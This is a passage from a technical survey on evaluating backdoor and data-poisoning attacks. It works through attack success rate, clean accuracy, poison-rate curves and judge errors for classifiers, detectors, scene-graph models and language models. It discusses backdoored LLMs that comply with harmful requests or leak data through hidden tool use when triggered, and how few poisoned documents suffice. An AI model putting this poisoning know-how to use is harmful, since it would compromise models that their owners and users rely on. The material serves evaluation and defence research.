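### Random targets

The *BadNets* attack that gives stickered traffic signs a random wrong label has no single target label against which to measure success. If an evaluator drew a random wrong label for each test sign and counted matches, even a perfect attack on three classes would score only 50%, because each sign has two possible wrong labels. Gu and colleagues therefore reported robust accuracy, the share of stickered signs still classified correctly, which was 1.3%.

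That figure is lower than guessing would produce, since a network that picked one of three classes at random would be right about a third of the time. To be wrong almost every time, the backdoored network has to recognise the sign and then output a different class, so this attack depends on recognition just as an all-to-all attack does.

Lost accuracy also needs a baseline. The ordinary network scored 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on stickered ones, so the sticker alone lowered accuracy by 8 points. Accuracy fell most on speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 72.6%. The backdoored network scored 1.3% on stickered signs, so the backdoor lowered accuracy by a further 82.0 − 1.3 = 80.7 points.

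The comparison is less clear when the networks also differ in clean accuracy. After retraining on Swedish signs, the backdoored network's accuracy fell from 74.9% on clean signs to 61.6% on triggered ones, while the ordinary network's fell from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoored network was 8.6 points less accurate on triggered signs, but the trigger lowered its accuracy by 10.8 points more. The first figure compares the accuracy a user would get on triggered signs, and the second compares how strongly the trigger affects each network.

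### Averaging over inputs or over classes

When each class has its own target, each also has its own success rate, and there are two ways to combine these rates. Dividing all successes by all inputs gives large classes more weight, while averaging the class rates weights every class equally. Suppose three classes have 800, 150 and 50 test images and success rates of 95%, 60% and 20%. The average over inputs is 860 / 1,000, or 86%, and the average over classes is about 58%.

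The average over images and the plain mean of the class rates agree when classes are equal in size, as in CIFAR-10, and nearly agree on MNIST. The *BadNets* all-to-all error of 0.56% matches an average over images, and the plain mean of the ten digits is 0.57%. The gap is larger for the traffic signs. The ordinary network's accuracies on stickered stop, speed-limit and warning signs were 81.3%, 72.6% and 87.2%, which average 80.4%, but the published figure is 82.0%. Warning signs, which had the highest accuracy, make up nearly half of the test set by the earlier estimate, and this would raise an average over images.

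An average over inputs estimates how often the attack works on the test set's mix of inputs. An average over classes is better for judging whether the network has learned the whole rule, because a backdoor that fails on every rare class can still score well over inputs. A paper should average clean accuracy the same way it averages ASR. Otherwise, an all-to-all ASR could fall short of clean accuracy, its apparent ceiling, only because the two figures weight the classes differently.

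## Detectors and language models: success without a single class label

Every formula so far compares one label with another. An object detector instead returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and a language model returns text of any length. The evaluator has to decide what counts as a trial and as a success, and usually needs a substitute for clean accuracy.

### Clean performance of a detector

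To score a detector, evaluators match its boxes to the real objects in each image. A match requires the right class and enough overlap. They measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The usual minimum is 0.5.

The standard clean metric is mean average precision (mAP), which penalises both false alarms and misses. The evaluator ranks all boxes predicted for one class by confidence and works down the list. At each step, precision is the share of boxes so far that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. Suppose a test set contains two buses and the detector predicts three bus boxes. In order of confidence, they are a match, a false alarm and a match. Precision is 1/1 when the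 detector finds the first bus and 2/3 when it finds the second, so average precision for buses is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 83%.

Two mAP figures are comparable only if they use the same overlap (IoU) thresholds. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports both common versions for the YOLOv3 detector. Without a backdoor, the detector scored 68.86% at a threshold of 0.5 and 53.70% averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A backdoor lowered the first figure by 0.90 points and the second by 0.47. Comparing the clean detector's first figure with the backdoored detector's second would misleadingly show a drop of 15.6 points.

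### Which boxes count as manipulated

Lu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *AnywhereDoor*, built detectors that an attacker can direct to hide, relabel or invent objects by varying the trigger. They define

ASR = (number of manipulated boxes) / (number of targeted boxes)

To count both, they run the detector on each image without the trigger and then with it, ignoring boxes whose confidence is below 0.3. The targeted boxes come from the run without the trigger. The rule for success depends on the attacker's goal. The last column gives the ASR of one detector, Faster R-CNN, on photographs of 20 kinds of object:

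| Goal | What the denominator counts | Success | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one class | Boxes of that class | No box of that class still overlaps the original by more than 0.5 | 86.2 |
| Relabel one class as another | Boxes of the first class | A box of the second class overlaps the original by more than 0.5 | 80.6 |
| Relabel everything | All boxes | No overlapping box keeps the original class | 97.8 |
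| Invent objects | Images | More boxes with the trigger than without | 88.8 |

The detector's clean mAP was 53.1%, compared with 55.9% for an unpoisoned one. The 88.8% in the last row is the share of images with at least one extra box, so it is not comparable with the other three rates.

The targeted boxes come from the detector's own output, so an object that it misses without the trigger cannot count as hidden. The conditioned ASR for classifiers works similarly, but it also checks the untriggered answer against the true label. Zhao and colleagues instead score video frames, counting a hiding attack as successful in every triggered frame where the detector fails to find the person. Some of their footage shows people up to 17 metres away, and the ASR includes frames where an ordinary detector would also have missed the person.

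The rules in the table also overlap. A person relabelled as a bus counts as hidden under the first rule, and an object that vanishes counts as relabelled under the third. Under the second rule, a bus box counts as a success even if the detector still draws a person box in the same place.

*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) found that such double detections are common. It supplements ASR with a true detection rate, the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their true class. An earlier relabelling attack, *BadDet* (2022), had an ASR of 99.45% on the FCOS detector, with a true detection rate of 75.94%. In a classifier, those two rates could not add up to more than 100%. Here they add up to 175.39%, so at least 75.39% of the objects received both labels, if both rates cover the same objects. The attack introduced in *BadDet+* had a true detection rate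 of only 2.78%, but its ASR was slightly lower, at 99.28%, so ASR alone would rank it below the earlier attack, which usually left the true label in place.

*BadDet* scored attacks by mAP on triggered images. An attack succeeds if mAP is high against the attacker's labels or low against the true labels. Dunnett and colleagues object to using mAP for hiding attacks, because duplicate boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong classes all lower it even when the detector still finds the object. They counted objects individually for UBA, a hiding attack that its inventors had evaluated by mAP, and found that it hid only 28.65% of triggered objects on FCOS.

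A detector's backdoor can also activate when it should not. Zhao and colleagues use a person with an umbrella overhead as the trigger, and measure a false trigger rate on frames that show a person and an umbrella arranged differently. For relabelling attacks on YOLOv8, a newer detector, this rate was 0.78%, 0.00% and 10.99% on three videos. The third video contained many arrangements close to the boundary of the trigger's definition, and it also had the lowest ASR, 92.47%.

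### Relations between objects

False activation matters even more in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A scene-graph model lists the relations in a picture as triplets, such as "woman, next to, car". The attacker wants a green patch in the corner of the image to change the relation to "in front of" in every triplet that ends in "car", without changing any other triplet.

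The usual clean metric is recall at K, the share of an image's true triplets that appear among the model's K most confident ones, averaged over images. Chang and colleagues add three measures for the affected pairs, meaning pairs of objects whose second member is a car:

- Success recall is the share of affected pairs in triggered images for which the attacker's triplet appears in the top K.
- False activation recall is the share of affected pairs in clean images for which "in front of" appears in the top K although the true relation is a different one.
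- The difference is success recall minus false activation recall.

They tried three ways of training the backdoor. The first, plain poisoning, only trains the model on images that carry the patch and the attacker's labels. The second, ranking, also pushes the attacker's triplet up the model's list. The full method adds a third element, which trains the model to tell triggered affected pairs from clean ones and from other pairs. These are the results for a model called RelationFormer with K = 100, in per cent:

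| Model | Clean recall, all pairs | Clean recall, affected pairs | Success recall | False activation recall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 29.0 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Plain poisoning | 25.0 | 17.1 | 21.4 | 21.2 | 0.2 |
| Ranking | 24.6 | 12.1 | 29.7 | 29.5 | 0.2 |
| Full method | 27.9 | 27.1 | 48.5 | 4.7 | 43.8 |

The ranking method raised success recall from 0.7% to 29.7%, but the poisoned model put people and objects "in front of" cars almost as often when the patch was absent. It had learned a bias about cars and had hardly connected it to the trigger. Plain poisoning had the same result at lower rates. Comparing the poisoned model's results on triggered and clean images reveals this problem. Subtracting an unpoisoned model's success recall, as one would to correct for a classifier's baseline ASR, would not reveal it, because the unpoisoned model rarely makes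 the mistake.

Overall clean recall is a poor measure of such damage because affected pairs are rare, so Chang and colleagues report clean recall on those pairs separately. The attackers poisoned 530 images containing such a pair, 0.7% of the training set. If the test set has the same share, a model that failed on every affected pair would lose at most about 0.2 points of overall recall (0.007 × 27.7). The ranking method lost 4.4 points, so nearly all of that loss must have come from other relations.

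A success recall of 48.5% is also high for this task, because an attack counts as successful only if the model locates both objects and ranks the triplet in its top 100. On clean images, the same model recovered only 27.1% of the true relations for these pairs.

### Text that must match a target

The simplest goal for a backdoored language model is a fixed output. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoors in text generation, include attacks that make a model answer triggered requests with a set refusal message. Success means producing that message. Their results give the rate with and without the trigger, for both the backdoored model and the original. These are some of the figures for an attack that inserts a single trigger word, in per cent:

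| Attacker's goal | Model | Original, no trigger | Original, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set refusal message | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.30 | 0.21 | 2.50 | 94.50 |
| Wrong sentiment label | LLaMA-2-7B | 52.15 | 53.66 | 56.18 | 100.00 |
| Harmful compliance | LLaMA-2-13B | 10.53 | 15.79 | 9.09 | 90.91 |
| Harmful compliance | Mistral-7B | 84.47 | 83.21 | 57.92 | 89.80 |

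For the refusal message, the rate without the trigger is close to zero, so subtracting it from the ASR changes little. That rate still belongs in the report, because a damaged model that refused every request would also have an ASR of 100%.

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* counts an attack as successful when the model's output exactly matches the attacker's target, and a clean response as accurate when it exactly matches the reference answer. Exact matching suits labels and fixed messages. But a refusal worded slightly differently from the target would count as a failed attack, and a request for a poem has no single correct answer to match.

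For open-ended tasks, evaluators can use a general benchmark score as the clean metric. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies a backdoor that activates hidden tool use in agents, which are models that can operate software tools. The backdoored agents scored less than 1% below the originals on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers. ASR exceeded 94% on 1,000 triggered queries in every configuration. In one of the models, the backdoor activated on 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries when the trigger was one word and on 0.3% when it was two.

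When triggers are rare, even a 0.3% rate of accidental activation can produce more accidental activations than triggered ones. Suppose one query in 1,000 carries the trigger and the ASR is 96%. Out of a million queries, the backdoor would activate on 960 triggered ones and about 3,000 ordinary ones. About three in four activations would therefore be accidental, and each of these gives the owner a chance to notice the backdoor.

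### Wrong answers to questions

When the attacker wants a wrong answer, the target can change with each prompt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers factual questions in which the user often suggests an answer. A trigger phrase makes the model agree with the suggestion. An attack succeeds when the model follows a wrong suggestion. Correct suggestions do not count, just as inputs already in the target class do not count in the stricter ASR for classifiers.

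The clean metric is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, about 88%. If those prompts carry similar wrong suggestions, the model follows them between 0% and 12% of the time without the trigger. Clean accuracy does not distinguish agreeing with the user from making some other mistake, so the evaluator has to count the answers that follow the suggestion separately.

In the sentiment row of the table above, the original model already "succeeds" on about half of the reviews without the trigger, probably because the task has two labels and half of the test reviews truly have the target one. Another attack in *BackdoorLLM* had an ASR of 87.50% on the same model and task. If half of the reviews belonged to the target class and the model labelled them all correctly, the ASR over non-target inputs was 75%.

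### Requests that a model should refuse

In the third kind of attack, the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The rate without the trigger matters most here, because models differ greatly in how often they refuse. In the table, the backdoored LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B have nearly the same ASR, about 90%. But the original LLaMA complied with 15.79% of triggered requests, while the original Mistral complied with 83.21%. Poisoning added 75 percentage points to LLaMA's rate and 6.6 to Mistral's.

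Within the backdoored Mistral, the trigger raised compliance from 57.92% to 89.80%. This 31.9-point gap measures how far the model's behaviour depends on the trigger. It is larger than the 6.6 points an attacker gained by poisoning the model, mainly because the backdoored model refused untriggered requests more often than the original did. The training data probably caused those extra refusals, since this kind of attack pairs the same harmful requests with refusals when the trigger is absent. The same attack had the opposite effect on LLaMA-2-7B, where it raised compliance without the trigger from 21.05% to 35.40%.

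*ToxScreen* (2026) found a similar problem in models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Backdoors designed to stop the models from refusing had ASRs of 72% to 82%, but the models also complied with 23% to 45% of harmful requests without the trigger. A buyer could therefore reject one of these models after testing it on harmful requests, even without finding the trigger. With the study's other successful attacks, models showed the targeted behavior without the trigger about as often as an unpoisoned model did.

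"Clean accuracy" can mean something unusual in this setting. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, built on BackdoorLLM and counted any non-refusal of a triggered harmful request as a success. A refusal of the same kind of request without the trigger counted towards clean accuracy. Their results, in per cent, were:

| Model | ASR | "Clean accuracy" | Implied compliance without the trigger |
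|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95.2 | 78.9 | 21.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 89.47 | 84.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.1 | 78.9 | 21.1 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 85.7 | 98.7 | 1.3 |

The last column is 100 minus the one before it, so this clean accuracy is the untriggered rate in another form. Makhlouf and colleagues interpret it as preserved performance on normal tasks, but a model that refused every untriggered request, including harmless ones, would score 100%. Measuring usefulness also requires testing the model on ordinary questions. Counting non-refusals can also inflate the ASR, because an incoherent reply to a triggered request counts as a success.

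### Errors made by an automated judge

Counting harmful answers rather than non-refusals requires reading the responses. When there are thousands, evaluators usually have another model, called the judge, read them. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human majority votes on the same 596 responses. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were general chat models given a short instruction.

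A judge's precision is the share of responses it calls harmful that humans also call harmful. Its recall is the share of responses that humans call harmful that it also flags. Gao's figures imply that humans judged about 270 of the 596 responses harmful, or 45.3%. The last two columns below also follow from Gao's figures:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Judged harmful (%) | Multiplied by precision (%) |
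|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.8 | 44.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

If these had been responses to triggered prompts, the reported ASR would have ranged from 3.0% to 52.8%, depending on the judge. The chat models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger or better-instructed judges may come closer to the human figure.

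Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. For the dedicated classifier, this gives 52.8% × 0.835 = 44.1%, which removes about 52 false alarms and comes within 1.2 points of the human figure. The remaining gap comes from seven harmful responses that the classifier missed, which the correction cannot restore. Phi-3.5-mini missed about 95 harmful responses, so the correction moves its ASR further from the human figure, from 36.2% to 29.4%. Dividing by recall as well gives 29.4% / 0.648 = 45.3%, but this works only if the judge's recall is known for the same kind of responses.

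Precision also depends on the share of responses that are harmful, so a value measured on one set may not hold for another. The dedicated classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. Suppose a repaired model gives harmful answers to 3% of triggered prompts. The classifier would flag 0.03 × 97.4% + 0.97 × 16%, or about 18%. Multiplying by the measured precision of 0.835 gives an estimate of 15%, five times the true rate, because most of the flagged responses are false alarms.

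The same problem affects comparisons with and without the trigger. Let h be the true rate of harmful responses, R the judge's recall and F the share of harmless responses it flags. Then

reported rate = h·R + (1 − h)·F

If R and F are the same for triggered and untriggered responses, the difference between the two reported rates is the true difference multiplied by R − F. A true difference of 80 points would appear as 65 with the dedicated classifier and 13 with Qwen2.5-7B. But R and F may differ between the two sets of responses, because the trigger changes what the model writes. Evaluators should therefore check the judge against human labels on a sample from each set.

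## Curves: both rates against the poison rate, and against each other

One clean accuracy and one ASR describe a single trained network. Poisoning more of the training set tends to raise ASR and lower clean accuracy, so an attacker can usually choose among networks with different trade-offs. A curve shows these trade-offs by plotting both metrics at several poison rates.

### How to make a curve

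The evaluator picks a list of poison rates, builds a poisoned training set for each, and trains a network from scratch on each set. The architecture, training recipe, trigger and target stay the same. The evaluator then measures each network's clean accuracy and ASR on the same test images and plots both against the poison rate.

Poison rates often span several orders of magnitude, so they are best plotted on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. In their clean-label attacks, Turner and colleagues poisoned 20, 75, 300, 1,250 and 5,000 images, each number about four times the one before. On a linear axis, the first three points would fall in the leftmost 6% of the plot. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the reference model, whose poison rate is zero, cannot be plotted as a point. Its clean accuracy and baseline ASR can instead be drawn as horizontal lines to show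 where the two curves start.

It takes less compute to train one network and test it at intervals as it is trained on more poisoned data. But the later points come from a network that has also trained for longer, so poisoning may not explain the whole rise in ASR.

ASR typically rises steeply over a narrow range of poison rates and then levels off near its maximum, while clean accuracy falls slowly. A likely reason is that a fixed trigger is easy to learn, so a few examples are enough. Further examples add little to ASR, but each still puts a wrong label on an otherwise ordinary picture, which probably lowers clean accuracy.

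Gu and colleagues plotted both error rates against the share of backdoored training images for handwritten digits. As that share grew, the error on clean images rose and the error on triggered images fell. They noted that the attack worked even when only 10% of the training images were backdoored, a share that is large by the standard of later results. Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 and needed only about 75 of 50,000 images, or 0.15%. They point out that Gu's attacker trains the network and so has little reason to use fewer poisoned images.

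### Four networks, several curves

Chen and colleagues published enough figures to work through a curve by hand. Their trigger is a picture of Hello Kitty blended into a face:

blended image = α × pattern + (1 − α) × face

The attacker can use a small α in training, so that nobody notices the poisoned images, and a larger one at test time. These are the results for a training blend of 0.02, with the rates in per cent:

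| Poisoned images | ASR, test blend 0.2 | ASR, test blend 0.1 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 83.00 | 37.26 | 97.26 |
| 230 | 91.79 | 48.03 | 97.19 |
| 577 | 99.89 | 92.96 | 97.13 |
| 1,154 | 99.92 | 94.01 | 95.59 |

An attacker using the stronger test trigger would do better to stop at 577 poisoned images. Going from 115 to 577 raises ASR by 16.89 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.13 points. Doubling the number from 577 adds 0.03 points of ASR and lowers clean accuracy by another 1.54 points, which is about 198 more mistakes on the 12,830 clean test images.

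Only ten of those test images show the target person, so nearly all the new mistakes are on other people. A 2% blend barely changes a face, so the attacker has in effect given more than a thousand ordinary-looking faces the wrong name. That may make the network less sure of everyone, which matters because Chen and colleagues count a prediction only if its probability exceeds 0.85. With a 5% training blend, which is easier to tell from a clean face, the last doubling lowered clean accuracy by only 0.39 points.

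The smaller steps of 0.07 and 0.06 points in clean accuracy mean little, because ten runs of another attack in the same study differed by up to 0.35 points. Each plotted value therefore needs an error bar.

The two ASR columns come from the same four networks. With 230 poisoned images, the attack succeeds 92% of the time at one test strength and 48% at the other. The effect is larger still for a trigger made of random noise, here with a training blend of 0.2:

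| Poisoned images | ASR, test blend 0.1 | ASR, test blend 0.2 | ASR, test blend 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1.83 | 53.74 | 97.43 |
| 230 | 5.06 | 74.70 | 99.92 |
| 577 | 6.80 | 75.02 | 99.97 |
| 1,154 | 14.17 | 93.15 | 100 |

A reader who saw only the 0.1 column would conclude that the attack fails, while the 0.5 column suggests that 115 images are plenty. A claim about how much poison an attack needs is therefore incomplete unless it states the trigger strength at test time.

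### What the poison rate is a share of

Two papers can plot the same experiment at different places on the horizontal axis. One reason is that some attackers add poisoned images and others replace clean ones. Gu and colleagues pick a fraction p of the training set and add backdoored copies of those images to it, so the poisoned share of the final set is

p / (1 + p)

If the poisoned examples added equal 10% of the clean set, they make up 9.1% of the training set, a difference that hardly matters on a logarithmic axis. The difference does matter at 100%, where they make up only half of the training set. Replacing clean examples with poisoned ones also removes good data, which may partly explain a fall in clean accuracy.

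The denominator of the poison rate can be the target class instead of the whole training set. Turner and colleagues plot their clean-label attacks against the poisoned share of the target class, but their repeat of the *BadNets* attack against the poisoned share of the whole set, so 75 images appear as 1.5% in one plot and 0.15% in the other. When classes are the same size, the two rates differ by a factor equal to the number of classes.

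Chen's figures show how much the poisoned share of the whole training set can differ from the poisoned share of the target class. The dataset has about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, or roughly 470 each. The largest dose, 1,154 poisoned images, is only 0.2% of the total, but it would be more than twice the number of genuine images of an average target person. The 0.2% also depends on what counts as the training set. Each pass through the data uses a balanced sample of 115,470 images, and 1,154 is 1% of that.

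A plot should therefore give the number of poisoned examples as well as the poison rate, and state whether the attacker added them or replaced clean examples with them.

### Curves for correctly labelled poison

Turner and colleagues plotted a separate curve for each of the ten possible target classes in their clean-label attack with slightly distorted images. With 75 poisoned images, the attack exceeded 50% ASR for half the classes.

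Averaging the ten curves would hide those differences and could also change the shape. If ASR jumped from 0% to 100% for every target class, but at a different number of images for each, the average would climb gradually even though no single attack's ASR does.

Clean accuracy in these experiments stayed at about 87%, or 92% when the training data included randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images, until the attacker poisoned the entire target class. The network then relied on the trigger alone to recognise that class and misclassified every clean image in it. Since the class is a tenth of the test set, overall accuracy must have fallen by about nine points. The experiments tested no doses between 25% and 100% of the class, so the drop could begin anywhere in that range.

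The training recipe affects the ASR curve as well. When shifted and flipped copies of the images were used in training, a trigger in one corner became almost useless, while a trigger repeated in all four corners worked better than it did without them. An attacker who measured the curve with one recipe could badly misjudge how much poison is needed against a victim who uses another.

Large benchmarks have to limit the number of points on each curve. BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, covers five poison rates, 20 attacks, 32 defences, four network architectures and four datasets. Testing every combination would require 51,200 evaluations, and they ran 11,492. A curve with five poison rates can show that ASR rises between two of them, but not where in that interval the rise occurs.

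### Plotting ASR against the loss of accuracy

Pang and colleagues criticise reporting only one ASR and one clean accuracy drop, because the pair does not show how an attack trades one off against the other. An attack with an ASR of 90% and a drop of 0.2 points might reach 99% with a drop of 0.3 points, or it might need a drop of 3 points. They recommend plotting the two metrics against each other, with one point for each setting of the attack.

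Chen's figures provide two such curves, for training blends of 0.02 and 0.05. The test blend is 0.2, and the drops are measured from the unpoisoned network's 97.83%:

| Poisoned images | Drop, blend 0.02 | ASR, blend 0.02 | Drop, blend 0.05 | ASR, blend 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.57 | 83.00 | 0.10 | 75.44 |
| 230 | 0.64 | 91.79 | 0.21 | 95.70 |
| 577 | 0.70 | 99.89 | 0.22 | 99.61 |
| 1,154 | 2.24 | 99.92 | 0.61 | 99.99 |

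The two blends' ASR curves cross repeatedly when plotted against the number of poisoned images. The fainter blend has the higher ASR at 115 and 577 images, and the stronger one at 230 and 1,154. When ASR is plotted against the accuracy drop instead, the stronger blend is better throughout. Its second point (a drop of 0.21 and an ASR of 95.70%) has a smaller drop and a higher ASR than the fainter blend's first two points, and its last point beats the fainter blend's other two on both measures.

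One attack dominates another if, for every point on the other's curve, it has a point that is at least as good on both metrics and better on one. The stronger blend dominates, though by margins as small as 0.09 points of accuracy, which is within the variation between runs. Dominance also depends on which factors the plot includes. An attacker who can insert only 115 images gets a higher ASR from the fainter blend, which someone inspecting the data is also less likely to notice.

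Pang and colleagues compare whole curves by the area under each one. They vary the fraction of triggered training images, keep only networks whose accuracy drops by at most 3%, and rescale both metrics so that each attack's lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A smaller area means that the attack gains most of its ASR before it loses much accuracy. All the attacks they plotted did this to some degree. Input-Model Co-optimization (IMC), which optimises the trigger and the network together, had the smallest area.

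The rescaling removes the information needed to tell whether one attack dominates another. Applied to the table above, with straight lines between the points, it gives an area of about 0.04 for the fainter blend and 0.13 for the stronger one, so the fainter blend scores better even though the stronger one dominates it. This happens because the fainter blend's last drop, 2.24, stretches the scale and shrinks its earlier drops. The area describes the shape of a curve, so a reader also needs the original values to judge which attack is better.

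### Other ways to trace the exchange

The poison rate is only one setting that an attacker can vary. An attacker who controls training can keep the data fixed and change how much each goal counts. Pang and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

loss on triggered inputs, scored against t + λ × loss on clean inputs, scored against their true labels

Raising λ favours clean accuracy over ASR, so training at several values of λ traces a curve of one against the other. Later in the same paper, λ multiplies the triggered loss, which reverses its effect, so readers could misinterpret the direction of a plot labelled only "λ".

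The same mixing coefficient can also have very different effects in different training methods. At 0.01, the *BadNets* attack had an ASR of 21.6% when the coefficient weighted the loss, 59.3% when the attackers mixed triggered images into the whole dataset, and 72.4% when they added some to every batch, the small group of images that a network processes before each update. Plotting ASR against accuracy drop avoids this problem because both axes mean the same thing whatever setting the attacker varied.

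Gu and colleagues traced an exchange by editing a finished network. They found neurons in the US traffic-sign network that responded only to the trigger and multiplied those neurons' input weights by a factor k. They then retrained each edited network to read Swedish signs. Low accuracy on triggered signs again means success. The figures are in per cent, and the last column is the difference between the two before it:

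| k | Accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, triggered signs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

The first step gives the attacker the best trade-off, lowering triggered accuracy by 11.9 points and clean accuracy by 3.6. From k = 50 to k = 100, triggered accuracy falls by another 3.5 points and clean accuracy by 3.0. The gap between them hardly changes, so by then the edit is damaging the network in general and adding little to the trigger's effect. Triggered accuracy alone would make the attack appear to improve all the way to k = 100.

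Gu and colleagues single out k = 20, where they report that accuracy falls by 25% on triggered signs and 3% on clean ones. Measured against the honestly trained Swedish network, the table shows drops of 25.1 percentage points on triggered signs and 4.4 on clean ones.

### When neither attack is better

If two trade-off curves cross, neither attack is better at every drop in clean accuracy. Suppose attack A reaches an ASR of 95% at a drop of 0.5 points and 96% at a drop of 3 points, while attack B reaches 80% and 99.9% at the same drops. A is better if the victim would notice a loss of one point, and B is better if the victim tolerates a loss of three, so ranking the attacks requires first setting a limit on the drop.

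Evaluators often cap the drop in clean accuracy without discussing the cap's effect. Pang and colleagues capped it at 3% when they compared how attacks respond to larger triggers, so their comparison is fair at that limit. For these two invented attacks, a 3% cap would rank B first and a 0.5% cap would rank A first.

Single pairs leave the same uncertainty. Pang and colleagues tested whether an attacker should retrain a clean network or train a backdoored one from scratch. These are the results, in per cent for ASR and points for the drop:

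| Attack | ASR, retrained | Drop, retrained | ASR, from scratch | Drop, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4 | 1.3 | 76.9 | 0.7 |
| TrojanNN | 91.5 | 0.4 | 98.9 | 0.6 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 79.2 | 0.6 | 81.2 | 0.7 |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| IMC | 100.0 | 2.8 | 100.0 | 0.9 |

They conclude that training from scratch tends to make attacks more effective, which is true if only ASR is considered. On both metrics together, it is better for BadNets and IMC and worse for Latent Backdoor. For the other two attacks, it raises ASR but lowers accuracy more. Most attackers would accept losing another 0.2 points of accuracy for TrojanNN's extra 7.4 points of ASR. But the retrained version might also reach 98.9% ASR if the attacker accepted a 0.6-point drop in accuracy, and only its full curve would show whether it does.

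### Whether to count poison or measure its share

Suppose an attack needs to poison 1% of a small training set. If the set becomes 100 times larger, the attacker may need 100 times as many poisoned examples, or the original number may still be enough. In the first case, the curves for the two datasets match when plotted against the poison rate, and in the second they match when plotted against the number of poisoned examples.

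*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The researchers then measured how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

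The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, where the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, so a plot against the poison rate would make large models look about 20 times easier to poison. A plot against the number of documents shows little difference between sizes.

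The result is strong evidence that the attack does not require a fixed percentage of the training data, but it does not show that the required number of poisoned documents is exactly constant. For each model size, the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have grown by up to two and a half times while the clean data grew more than twentyfold.

The study also measured ASR for a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. The researchers continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, and tested it along the way. Plotted against the number of poisoned examples seen so far, the ASR curves nearly coincided, except that the attack needed more examples when they were packed densely into a few batches. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.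 If so, even the number of poisoned examples is only an approximate predictor of ASR.

They also found that ASR started near 100% for every version but declined at different speeds when training continued on clean text. Once curves have levelled off, they can't show whether a backdoor will last.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a given number of poisoned examples, the amount of clean data had little effect on ASR, and clean accuracy stayed high.

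In an earlier study, by contrast, larger models needed more poisoned examples. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned three LLaMA models on one dataset of texts labelled by emotion. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an ASR of 100% at a poison rate of 3%, while the 13-billion and 30-billion models needed at least 5% and 10% for similar performance. Because the dataset was the same, a higher rate also meant more poisoned examples. "Similar performance" here includes a low rate of false activations, which is a stricter test than ASR alone. The tasks and training stages also differ, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but the number of poisoned examples needed may not stay nearly constant for every kind of backdoor.

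Its poison rate counts only "positive" examples, which teach the model to respond to the trigger. The attack also uses "negative" examples to prevent false activations, and the recommended number of these equals the number of positive examples. At a stated rate of 3%, the attacker may therefore have supplied twice that much data.

In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues report how a language model's compliance with triggered harmful requests changed with the number of poisoned training examples. The model complied with 82.71% of these requests after 100 poisoned examples and 87.88% after 400, with most of the increase coming before 200. They infer that the attack needs little poison, but supporting that requires the same model's compliance rate with no poisoned examples. Two unpoisoned models in the same benchmark complied with 16% and 83% of triggered requests. If this model's rate was also near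 83% before poisoning, the first 100 examples had almost no effect.

Some researchers now report the count beside each ASR. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pmeta-TLA*, attack networks that recognise spoken commands. They argue that poison rates are tiny and vary between datasets, which makes them a poor basis for comparison. For each attack, they give its best ASR and the number of poisoned recordings it took to get there. On a network called ERes2Net, the results for five earlier attacks were:

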